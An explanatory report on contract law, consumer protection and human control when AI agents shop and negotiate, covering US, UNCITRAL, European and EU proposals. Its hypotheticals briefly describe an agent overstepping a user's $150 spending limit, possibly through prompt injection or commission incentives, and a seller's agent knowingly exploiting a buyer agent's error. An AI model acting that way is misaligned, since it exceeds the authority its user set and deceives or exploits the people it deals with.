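# Accountability and human control when AI agents buy and negotiate

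## How an AI agent buys or negotiates for a person

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying or bargaining, with limited step-by-step direction. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that browses the web for someone, compares prices, selects items and completes the checkout. With a price-comparison site, the person still decides what to buy, accepts the seller's terms and pays. An agent can do all three itself, which leaves courts, banks and shops to work out whether the person really made the purchase.

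The user is the person or business the agent acts for. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent, such as OpenAI, Google or Amazon. The seller offers the goods or services, and may use an agent of its own. Sales often go through a platform, which is a marketplace or app where sellers list their goods. The user's bank holds the account or issues the card, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the payment from that bank to the seller's bank. One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, supplies a shopping agent, runs the marketplace that the agent searches, and sells goods there.

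### One purchase, step by step

A purchase starts with the user's instruction to the agent, which is usually vague. When Google demonstrated its Gemini assistant in November 2026, one errand was to buy a USB-C charger. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini compared chargers, asked about wattage and colour, found a discount code worth $10 and checked out through Google Pay. The questions were needed because "a charger" leaves most of the decision open. Gabriel and colleagues point out that an agent makes serious mistakes if it asks too little and loses the convenience that made it worth using if it asks too much.

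Next, the agent searches for offers. It may search the provider's own product listings, a platform's catalogue or the sellers' websites, but some of these sources are closed to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets. The agent may therefore leave some offers out of its comparison, and the user may never learn which ones.

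When sellers post fixed prices, the agent ranks the offers it has found. When the price is negotiable, the agent exchanges offers with the seller or the seller's agent until one side accepts or walks away. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a Future of Privacy Forum paper, considers a case in which a person's buying agent deals with a platform's system that can negotiate quantity and price. Google's demonstration included a discount code but no bargaining. An agent that bargains needs more detailed instructions, including the highest price the user would pay, what the user would give up for a lower price (faster delivery, for example), and whether it may reveal either to the other side.

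The agent then chooses one item from one seller. Payments from sellers can affect this choice. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, noted in May 2026 that Amazon's shopping assistant would include sponsored products in its recommendations.

Next, a contract forms when someone accepts the seller's terms on price, delivery and returns. The contract is normally between the user and the seller, and the agent provider arranges the sale without being a party to it. For example, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that OpenAI's users deal directly with businesses, which keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service.

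It is risky for the provider to give the agent the user's card number, because the agent reads untrusted web pages. Newer systems use a payment token instead, a substitute with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The seller's payment company sends the token into the card network, the network matches it to the real card, and the user's bank approves or declines the charge. The bank may decline a legitimate purchase because fraud filters built for human shoppers can flag an agent's purchase as fraud.

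The seller delivers, and if something is wrong, the user usually complains to the seller first. If that fails, the user can go to the bank, which may start a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment through the card network's dispute procedure. Visa has told Global News that it will handle disputes over agents' purchases under the same fundamental rules as any other transaction. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical document for payment companies, leaves refunds and chargebacks with the seller and its payment company. Complaints therefore ordinarily go through the seller, the bank and the card network, and can easily bypass the company whose software picked the item.

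### How much the user hands over

Users can give an agent one of three levels of authority: only to recommend purchases, to buy after the user approves, or to buy on its own within limits. By late 2026, large companies offered all three, sometimes in a single product. An autonomy setting is the user's choice of which deals the agent may make without asking.

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, open to all US customers, can do everything from recommending products to buying them. According to Amazon, it helps customers choose by comparing products side by side, writing buying guides and showing up to a year of price history. It can also add items such as pet food or detergent to a cart on a schedule, leaving the customer to review the cart and check out. And it can buy an item without further approval once the price falls to a level the customer has set.

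OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first wallet that both lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for each purchase. After adding a card once, the user reviews the items, the total and the selected card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This is a confirmation, the user's approval of a specific deal before the agent concludes it. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, and the card network issues a token only after that. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The company has 1.2 billion weekly users, but it first opened the wallet only to adult Pro subscribers in the US with US-issued cards, who reach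 it through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents.

Four days later, Google made Gemini's task mode free in six countries and announced further features, starting in the US (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Users can set a hard spending cap, and Google designed Gemini to pause for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". The agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Google acknowledged that its testing had not removed every mistake.

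Amazon's Auto Buy feature places orders on its own, but the agent decides little more than when to buy, because the shopper has already picked the exact product and the price. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, which uses the assistant's earlier name, describes the set-up. The shopper opens a product page, asks for the item at a given price or discount, confirms the figure and ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy". ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* explains that the software then checks the price every 30 minutes and, when it hits the target, orders with the shopper's default card and address. The shopper gets a notice and has 24 hours to cancel. A request stays live for up to six months.

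A user who says "buy me running shoes" and walks away lets the agent choose the shoe model, the seller, the price and the returns policy. OpenAI expects users to delegate this much eventually, pre-approving purchases by spending limit, category or time period, with biometric checks when they set the limits. Visa, which agreed in June 2026 to connect its payment tools to OpenAI's agents, has described a similar path. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports a forecast by Visa's Jack Forestell that after a thousand approvals, the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" If he is right, many users will gradually give up confirmation out of boredom, without considering what they lose.

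### Accountability, control and the rules behind them

Accountability for a purchase means that someone must explain what happened and compensate for any loss. Human control means that a person can set limits on the agent, approve or refuse a deal, stop the agent and undo what it did. One well-known dispute was only about accountability. In November 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline responsible even though nobody there had approved the offer.

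Products differ in when they give the user control. Auto Buy lets the shopper set a limit, withdraw the request and cancel the order for up to a day, but doesn't let them approve the order at the time of sale. ChatGPT Wallet has the user approve the purchase first, but leaves undoing it largely to the seller's returns policy and the card's dispute protections. Giving the user more control can also make everyone else less accountable. A record that the user approved a purchase with a fingerprint protects them well if the agent buys something different, but it is equally good evidence against them if they approved the purchase without reading the details.

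Four kinds of rule bear on all this, and they differ in whom they bind.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | Everyone within its scope | Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law on electronic contracts | 49 of 50 states have adopted it |
| Proposed law | Nobody yet | The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act | Not in force |
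| Private contract rules | Those who have agreed to them | Visa's dispute rules; an agent provider's terms of use | In use |
| Voluntary technical standards | Those who choose to adopt them | OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* | Published; adoption is optional |

Providers write terms that disclaim responsibility for what their agents buy, but these terms cannot override every law. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals get out of some automated transactions if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that providers cannot remove this protection through their terms. It gives this as one reason many shopping agents still ask the user to confirm a purchase.

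A technical standard has no legal force of its own, but a card network can write it into the contracts that banks and sellers must sign, and a legislature can refer to it in a statute. Private rules can also restrict users' choices. Visa said that agents in its OpenAI arrangement could use customers' cards only at merchants that OpenAI had approved, so a user's agent could not shop elsewhere through that system, even where the law allowed it.

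### An invented example: the $189 shoes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most $150. The agent buys a $189 pair on final sale, which means the seller doesn't accept returns. It pays with the user's debit card, so the money comes directly from the user's bank account. The seller pays the agent's provider a 5% commission, or $9.45.

The agent overspent by $39, or 26% of the limit. A pair at exactly $150 from the same seller would have earned the provider $7.50, so the breach brought it an extra $1.95. This doesn't show why the agent overspent. It may have read an expired sale price, treated the limit as a preference, or encountered a prompt injection, which is text planted for an agent to read and mistake for an instruction. But an extra $1.95 on each of a million purchases would come to nearly $2 million, and nobody could see the pattern from a single receipt. The commission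 has a real precedent in Instant Checkout, an earlier OpenAI shopping feature. When it launched in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would take a small fee from the merchant on each purchase. OpenAI soon moved away from that feature, and Constantin reports that it takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now.

How the shoes were bought matters a great deal. If the agent had only recommended them, the user would have seen $189 and probably closed the page. If there was a confirmation step, the total was on the screen when the user approved the purchase. It is less certain that the user also saw the words "final sale", because descriptions of ChatGPT Wallet's review step list the items, the total and the card, but not return terms.

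If the agent bought alone, much depends on where the $150 limit was stored. If the limit exists only in the user's request, it works only if the model reads and follows it. The limit can also be built into the payment. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, each token carries a maximum amount and an expiry date, so a token capped at $150 should fail at a $189 checkout regardless of what the model decided. But if the system takes the maximum from the cart that the agent filled, the cap will be $189 and the payment will go through.

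Each of the other parties has a defense. The seller offered shoes at a posted price, on posted terms, to what looked like a willing buyer. The provider was never a party to the sale, and its terms may include a clause that makes the user responsible for mistakes. The bank received a valid payment credential for an account with enough money in it, and could not have known that the user had said $150.

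## When an agent's deal binds the person it acts for

The shoe seller argues that there is a contract because an order came in at the posted price. The user may reply, "I never agreed to pay $189", but courts generally judge agreement by what each side outwardly did, not what it privately wanted, and the seller received an order with a name, an address and a working card. Unusually, the order may have gone out without anyone reading it. Contract law handles this through attribution, which means linking an act to a person. If the order counts as the user's act, the user owes the price unless a separate rule, such as the law of mistake or a right to cancel, lets the user out of the contract.

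### US law: software can make the contract

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999. New York is the only state that hasn't adopted it, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act gives similar protection to contracts made by software, if the software's act is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

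The Act covers any "electronic agent", meaning a program used to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the order. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* repeats the model wording, so a user's agent and a shop's checkout software can make a binding sale in that state without the user knowing about it at the time.

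Section 14 removes the objection that nobody intended this particular deal. In the commissioners' view, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The commissioners regarded an electronic agent as a tool and counted its acts as those of the person using it. Their example was a business computer programmed to order goods when inventory data fall within set parameters.

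That example fits Amazon's Auto Buy better than it fits an agent told to find running shoes. The stock computer ordered what its owner had told it to order, whereas the shoe agent did something its user had ruled out, and the user had programmed nothing. The commissioners assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but added that software might come to act autonomously during the Act's lifetime, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They did not indicate whether such an interpretation should make users more or less responsible.

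A narrower question is whether a user has accepted a site's terms when an agent clicks "I agree" on a site the user has never visited. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, treats this as an open question and advises merchants either to make sure that a human is agreeing or to check that the user has expressly authorised the agent to accept terms. In the shoe example, the buyer would find it hard to dispute the price on this ground but might be able to dispute the "final sale" condition.

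### Section 10 and the user's own agent

The second paragraph of Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made when using "the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other side and take reasonable steps to return the goods. Anyone who has used or benefited from the goods loses the right to undo the mistake.

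A shopper who types 10 pairs into a shop's website instead of 1 can get out of the order if the site accepts it without a review screen. The paragraph does not cover a shopper who correctly asks for 1 pair but whose own agent orders 10, because the shopper made no error and the software that did was the shopper's own. The official comment confirms that the paragraph covers only human error. The commissioners called a mistake by the electronic agent itself a "system error" and generally left it to the law of mistake.

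The Future of Privacy Forum extends this way out of a deal to purchases by the user's own agent, but the statute's wording doesn't support that when the agent made the mistake. Section 10 is also limited to errors in transmission between the parties, so it doesn't cover an order for the wrong shoes that reaches the seller exactly as the agent sent it.

A user could argue that an agent run by OpenAI or Google is "the electronic agent of another person", namely the provider. At best this would help someone who mistyped an instruction, because the error must still be the individual's own. It also fits poorly with the commissioners' view that an electronic agent is the tool of whoever uses it. The argument is stronger when the seller runs the agent. Someone who mistypes a target price in Auto Buy for goods that Amazon itself sells is dealing with Amazon's software. But that shopper confirms the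 price and has 24 hours to cancel, which probably counts as an opportunity to correct the error.

Section 10's first paragraph does cover machine errors, but only when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. Large companies that trade by computer may have such agreements, but a shopper who sends an agent to an unfamiliar shop normally won't.

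That leaves the law of mistake, which the Act doesn't let the parties exclude by agreement. When only one side was mistaken, US courts broadly follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of case law. For relief, the mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the deal and seriously affect the exchange. It must also be true either that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A party who bore the risk of the mistake gets no relief, which is a problem for someone who knowingly used an agent that sometimes errs.

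### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. This one covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, so it clearly applies to agents built on language models. Like section 14, it stops a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it.

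Article 7 attributes the system's acts according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise the act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who gained from the act. Some of these point partly towards a provider that designed the agent and earns a commission, but a court would most naturally find that the shopper is the person using the agent to buy shoes.

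Article 8 then provides an exception, which UNCITRAL made optional for legislatures. The seller may not rely on an agent's act if the user "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The guide applies the article to programming errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. A prompt injection would be an example of third-party interference.

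If an agent bargaining over shoes listed at $189 offers $1,890, the user has a good case, because no shopper would reasonably expect that offer and no honest seller would think it deliberate. An order at the listed price would not alert the seller to a mistake. The first condition may also become harder to meet over time, because a user who has heard Google admit that mistakes remain will struggle to call an ordinary one unforeseeable. The seller can also exclude article 8 in the contract, since it applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", although consumer law may override such a term.

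There is no record of any state enacting the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview of model law enactments, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for this one, so an unreported enactment is possible (UNCITRAL, 2026). Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, reports in *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* that a new Commonwealth template aims to help countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, but the template is also only a model.

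In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius passed a law on similar subject matter, *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which upholds contracts between automated systems even if no person reviewed them. It has no counterpart to article 7 or article 8. Like section 10, its error rule covers a natural person who makes an input error on another party's system, but not someone whose own system made the error. The Act takes effect only on dates that the government fixes by proclamation.

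### Europe's model rules on digital assistants

The UNCITRAL text deliberately leaves out the relationship between the user and the company that supplies the agent. It preserves any claim the user already has against that company but creates no new ones. The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that develops proposals for European law, has tried to fill this gap for consumers. Its fellows adopted a set of model rules on 15 April 2025, according to its announcement, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025).

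The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* uses "digital assistant" to mean an AI application that a consumer uses in transactions. Its rules set detailed design requirements for these assistants and govern both their supply to consumers and the contracts they make. The rules also cover the supplier's liability to third parties, which could matter to a shop left with an unwanted order. Businesses' obligations vary with their size.

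A scheme of this kind can attribute a decision to one party and assign the risk to another. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), who helped lead the project, lists twelve guiding principles for automated decisions, with separate principles for attributing the decision and for allocating risk to the operator. A law could therefore hold the user to the sale, so that the seller gets paid, and still make someone else bear the cost of the agent's failure.

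The model rules have no legal force. The institute is now working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms that businesses can adopt voluntarily. The project is scheduled to run until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. EU law remains unclear. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, urges legislators to settle whether contracts concluded through AI agents are valid. He notes that EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, and that it is unsettled whether an agent can do this for them.

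### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v B2C2

Under both the law of mistake and article 8, the outcome depends on what the other side knew. When the other side is also a program, it may be hard to identify a person who had that knowledge. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems after changing passwords, and its own program for posting offers stopped working, which left few offers on the exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that certain customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The best offer came from B2C2, whose program was set to ask 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. That was roughly 250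 times the normal rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin before anyone noticed.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on terms that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the buyers' mistake cancelled the underlying sales. Four of the five judges disagreed, finding that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the sale. The trading programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had set them to do. To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority therefore examined its programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the trades took place. They found that he had not set the price of 10 bitcoin knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it and meaning to profit from that.

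Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought the error was so obvious that B2C2 should not keep the gain. Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to his approach, because it covers what the other party ought to have known.

The majority's test doesn't transfer easily to language models. An engineer who helped to train a model didn't set a price for running shoes, and the seller who deployed it may have typed only "get the best deal you can". The seller's agent might write in its working notes that the buyer's agent has misread the price, and then accept the offer. No human would have known of the mistake, and *Quoine* doesn't establish whether the notes count as the seller's knowledge. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind but decided to leave the matter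 to judges. *Quoine* also involved professional traders under Singapore law, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a consumer.

### A company's own chatbot: Moffatt v Air Canada

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a linked page on the same website, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small disputes.

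Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It had to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

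The decision makes it hard for a seller to disown its agent, but it doesn't establish that the agent can bind the seller to a contract. Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which compensates someone who reasonably relied on a careless false statement. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not consider how much care a company must take with a model whose answers vary. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself. If a user's agent instead read a seller's false answer and acted on it, a court would have to decide whether the user relied on a statement they never saw.

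### Tool, representative or legal person

These rules rest on different ideas of what an agent is, which lead to different results when it departs from its instructions. Both the US commissioners and UNCITRAL treat it as a tool, so whatever it does in the user's name is normally the user's act. The strongest objection is that this assumes control the user lacks. Someone who uses a commercial agent can't inspect the model and may get different purchases from the same instruction. Defenders can answer that the user chose to delegate and could have set a spending cap, whereas the shop could do nothing. That answer is persuasive in a dispute between the user and the shop, but much less so in one between the user and the provider, which built the agent.

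The law could instead treat the agent as a legal representative, like an employee sent to buy supplies. A representative binds the person it acts for only within its authority, which can be actual (based on the person's instructions) or apparent (based on what the person led the other side to believe). The $150 limit would then matter in law. But a human representative who exceeds that authority is usually liable to the seller, and software has no money to pay with, so the seller would bear a loss caused by a private instruction it could not see. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard US summary of agency law, accordingly treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

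One version of the theory treats the provider as the representative and the model as the provider's tool, which avoids the problem that a model has no assets to pay a claim. The Model Law is compatible with this approach, since UNCITRAL's guide preserves the law of agency and says that whoever uses an automated system may be using it on another person's behalf. But a provider may never have agreed to represent anyone, and its terms may expressly deny that it does.

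The most radical proposal is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but no EU law has created that status. The main objection is that an agent without assets would shield the company behind it from liability, roughly as Air Canada's argument would have done. A legislature could require each agent to hold capital or insurance, but it could just as well require the provider to insure itself. It would then not have to decide whether copies of the same model are separate legal persons.

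### The EU's 14-day right to change one's mind

Consumers in the EU often need none of these theories. Under the Consumer Rights Directive (2011), a consumer who buys from a business at a distance can withdraw within 14 days, counted from delivery for goods, without giving a reason. The business must refund the price and standard delivery charge, but it can wait until the goods come back or the consumer proves that they are on the way. The consumer usually pays the return postage, plus any loss in value from handling the goods more than was necessary to inspect them, such as running in shoes rather than just trying them on at home.

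This suits purchases by agents because the consumer needn't show who made the error, or that anyone did. A "final sale" clause can't remove the right. If the business fails to tell the consumer about the right, the period is extended by up to 12 months. It is uncertain whether telling only the consumer's agent is enough.

The exceptions cover many of the things people would like an agent to handle. Consumers have no right to withdraw from a hotel booking or event ticket for a specific date, and the directive's withdrawal rules don't apply to flights. Other exceptions include custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, sealed hygiene products once opened, and goods whose price follows the financial markets. Digital content is also exempt once the download or stream has begun, if the consumer agreed to this and accepted losing the right. The right doesn't cover purchases by businesses or from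 private sellers. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping, so buyers there depend mostly on the seller's returns policy.

### The shoes again, and a bad bargain

Under US law, the user who set a $150 limit probably owes the seller $189. Section 14 allows the contract to form, section 9 attributes the order to the user, and section 10's second paragraph does not help the user, who made no error on the seller's system. The law of mistake is unlikely to help either, because an extra $39 is hardly unconscionable and the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake in an order at the posted price. Article 8 would give the same result if a legislature enacted it. If the user had confirmed the purchase with the total on the screen, they could no longer argue that the agent lacked authority.

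The result could change if the seller had been able to see the limit. Suppose the agent had passed on a signed mandate, a tamper-evident digital record of what the user permitted it to buy, with a maximum of $150. A seller that still accepted $189 would have had reason to know of the mistake and could hardly claim to believe that the agent had authority. In the EU, the user could return the shoes within 14 days despite the "final sale" label. Payment law separately determines whether the debit-card charge was an unauthorised payment that the bank must refund.

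An agent that obeys its instructions can leave the user worse off. Suppose a user tells an agent to negotiate for a used laptop and pay no more than $800. The agent reveals the limit early, and the seller, who would have taken $600, holds out for $790. The user has overpaid by $190, or about 32%. Yet the agent stayed within its authority, because the user had approved any price up to $800, and nobody made a mistake about a term. Courts don't ordinarily undo a contract because it was a poor bargain, and in *Quoine* the court upheld even a price 250 times the market rate. An EU consumer could return the laptop only if the seller was a business. Otherwise the user could realistically bring a claim only against the agent provider, and that claim would depend on whether the provider owed the user any duty to bargain well.

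## How much the user must choose and confirm

Contract law mostly settles who owes what after an agent has acted. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that would apply earlier, when a consumer first switches an agent on. The provider would have to ask the consumer how much the agent may do alone, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask the consumer regardless of that answer. The rules are part of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that also covers subscriptions, influencer marketing and addictive design. They are not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions.

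### What the proposal covers

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (COM(2026) 1100) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The Commission's explanatory memorandum describes the old framework as "conceived in a market that pre-dated the data and attention economy". The new Act is a regulation, so it would apply directly, whereas the directive takes effect through 27 sets of national laws. According to *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the Act would cover every business that targets EU consumers, wherever the business is based.

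The proposal calls an agent an "automated system". According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, Article 3 defines this as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without needing a human to intervene. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirm that the definition includes AI systems under human oversight.

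The definition doesn't depend on the software being AI. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that another law firm, Bristows, thinks it could therefore cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. Bristows also thinks a tool stays covered even if the user approves every purchase. On that reading, the definition covers both ChatGPT Wallet, which always asks for approval, and Amazon's Auto Buy, which doesn't. It would also cover a printer that reorders its own ink, an example Freshfields used in 2025 to explain automated contracting. A chatbot that only compares shoes and leaves the checkout to the shopper would presumably not be covered, because its advice has no legal effect. Nor, presumably, would an agent that buys for a company, since the Act protects only consumers.

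### Three autonomy settings

Article 26 applies to any business that makes such software available to consumers, whether it is a shop with its own assistant or an independent provider whose agent buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer must expressly choose one of three autonomy settings:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
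- confirm nothing, so that the agent concludes contracts alone.

The consumer can change the setting at any time. Dolejš adds that the provider must offer controls that are easy to find and understand, and must send the consumer a record of the choice on a durable medium (one they can keep, such as an email). The consumer can also limit how long the choice lasts.

Because the choice must be express, a provider could hardly switch on full autonomy by default and treat silence as agreement. Consumer groups had asked for a similar safeguard. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer association DECO, argued that people often don't know that a chatbot or virtual assistant has made a contract for them, and that default settings may have nudged them into it.

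Before asking the user to confirm, the agent must show the main facts about the deal, including the price and the seller's identity. The recitals state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even when the agent is fully autonomous, so an EU shopper would keep the 14-day right of withdrawal.

Read literally, Article 26 gives every consumer all three options, so a provider whose agent always asks before buying would also have to build one that doesn't, which seems odd. OpenAI could reasonably object that it should be free to sell only the cautious version. Parliament and the Council could fix this by letting a provider offer only the first option.

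### The shoes under each setting

The table shows what Article 26 would require in the running shoes example if the limit were €150 and the agent were about to buy a pair for €189 or €140. The second setting assumes the user has told the agent to ask about anything above €150.

| Setting | €189 pair, no commission | €140 pair, no commission | Either pair, seller pays 5% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
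| Confirm everything | Must ask | Must ask | Must disclose and ask |
| Confirm above €150 | Must ask | Need not ask | Must disclose and ask |
| Confirm nothing | Need not ask | Need not ask | Must disclose and ask |

The last column comes from Article 26(4)(b). If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation regardless of the setting. Legal 500's analysis describes the result as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". A €9.45 commission on the €189 pair therefore requires confirmation even if the user asked never to be asked to confirm. A €7 commission on the €140 pair does too, though the user would probably have been happy to receive that pair without a question.

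The forced confirmation would also reveal the overspend, because the agent has to show the price, but this is a side effect. Paragraph 4(b) protects people from divided interests and does little about honest mistakes. An agent funded entirely by subscriptions could misread the €150 limit in the same way, and under the third setting Article 26 would let it pay €189 without asking. The user would have broken no rule, and the provider would have met the confirmation requirements.

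The paragraph's effect on a shop's own assistant is less clear. The recitals list sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences as examples of conflicts. If ordinary profit on the sale also counts, Amazon would have to ask the shopper again when an item reaches the Auto Buy target price, which would defeat the purpose of Auto Buy. Amazon could argue that its software isn't proposing anything because the shopper picked the product. The wording needs to settle this, because many of the agents people already use belong to companies that earn money from the sale.

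### Software on both sides, and financial services

Article 27 eases the duty to give information when both the buyer and the seller use automated systems. Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, explains that existing duties fit these transactions badly because EU consumer law is designed for a person reading a screen, and it limits and arranges disclosures to suit human attention. Two programs that trade through an API, a channel for exchanging data directly, don't use a screen and can process long documents easily. He argues that companies should build information, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use, which he calls "compliance by protocol".

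In practice, the easing probably matters most for purchases that nobody confirms. If the user must approve the shoes, the agent has to show the user the price and the seller's name, which it can do only if the seller's software has supplied them.

Article 26 does not cover financial services. An agent that chose a loan or an insurance policy would not have to offer the three settings, or to stop and ask when a lender was paying the agent's provider. This is a large gap, because a bad loan can cost far more than a bad pair of shoes and commissions are common in both lending and insurance. The EU regulates financial services separately. Since June 2026, for instance, consumers dealing with a financial firm's chatbot have had the right to ask for a person. But that right applies to the firm selling the product, and doesn't help someone whose own agent has picked the wrong one. If a shopper bought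 the €189 shoes in instalments, Article 26 might cover the sale but not the credit.

### Fines and dates

A provider that ignored Article 26 would automatically commit an unfair commercial practice, because Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the new digital rules unfair, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A regulator wouldn't need to prove separately that the conduct was unfair.

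For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cross-border cases, national law would have to allow maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover figures are unavailable. For a provider with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €1 billion from the affected countries, the Commission could impose a fine of up to €600 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €40 million. Dolejš, citing the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that small companies would not be exempt and that size would count only when an authority sets the penalty.

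The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for a law that requires companies to redesign interfaces. The calendar date is still uncertain because negotiations have only begun. Under a timetable cited in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments from the Science Media Center Germany, the whole Act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

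### Why the AI Act rarely requires a human to approve a purchase

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

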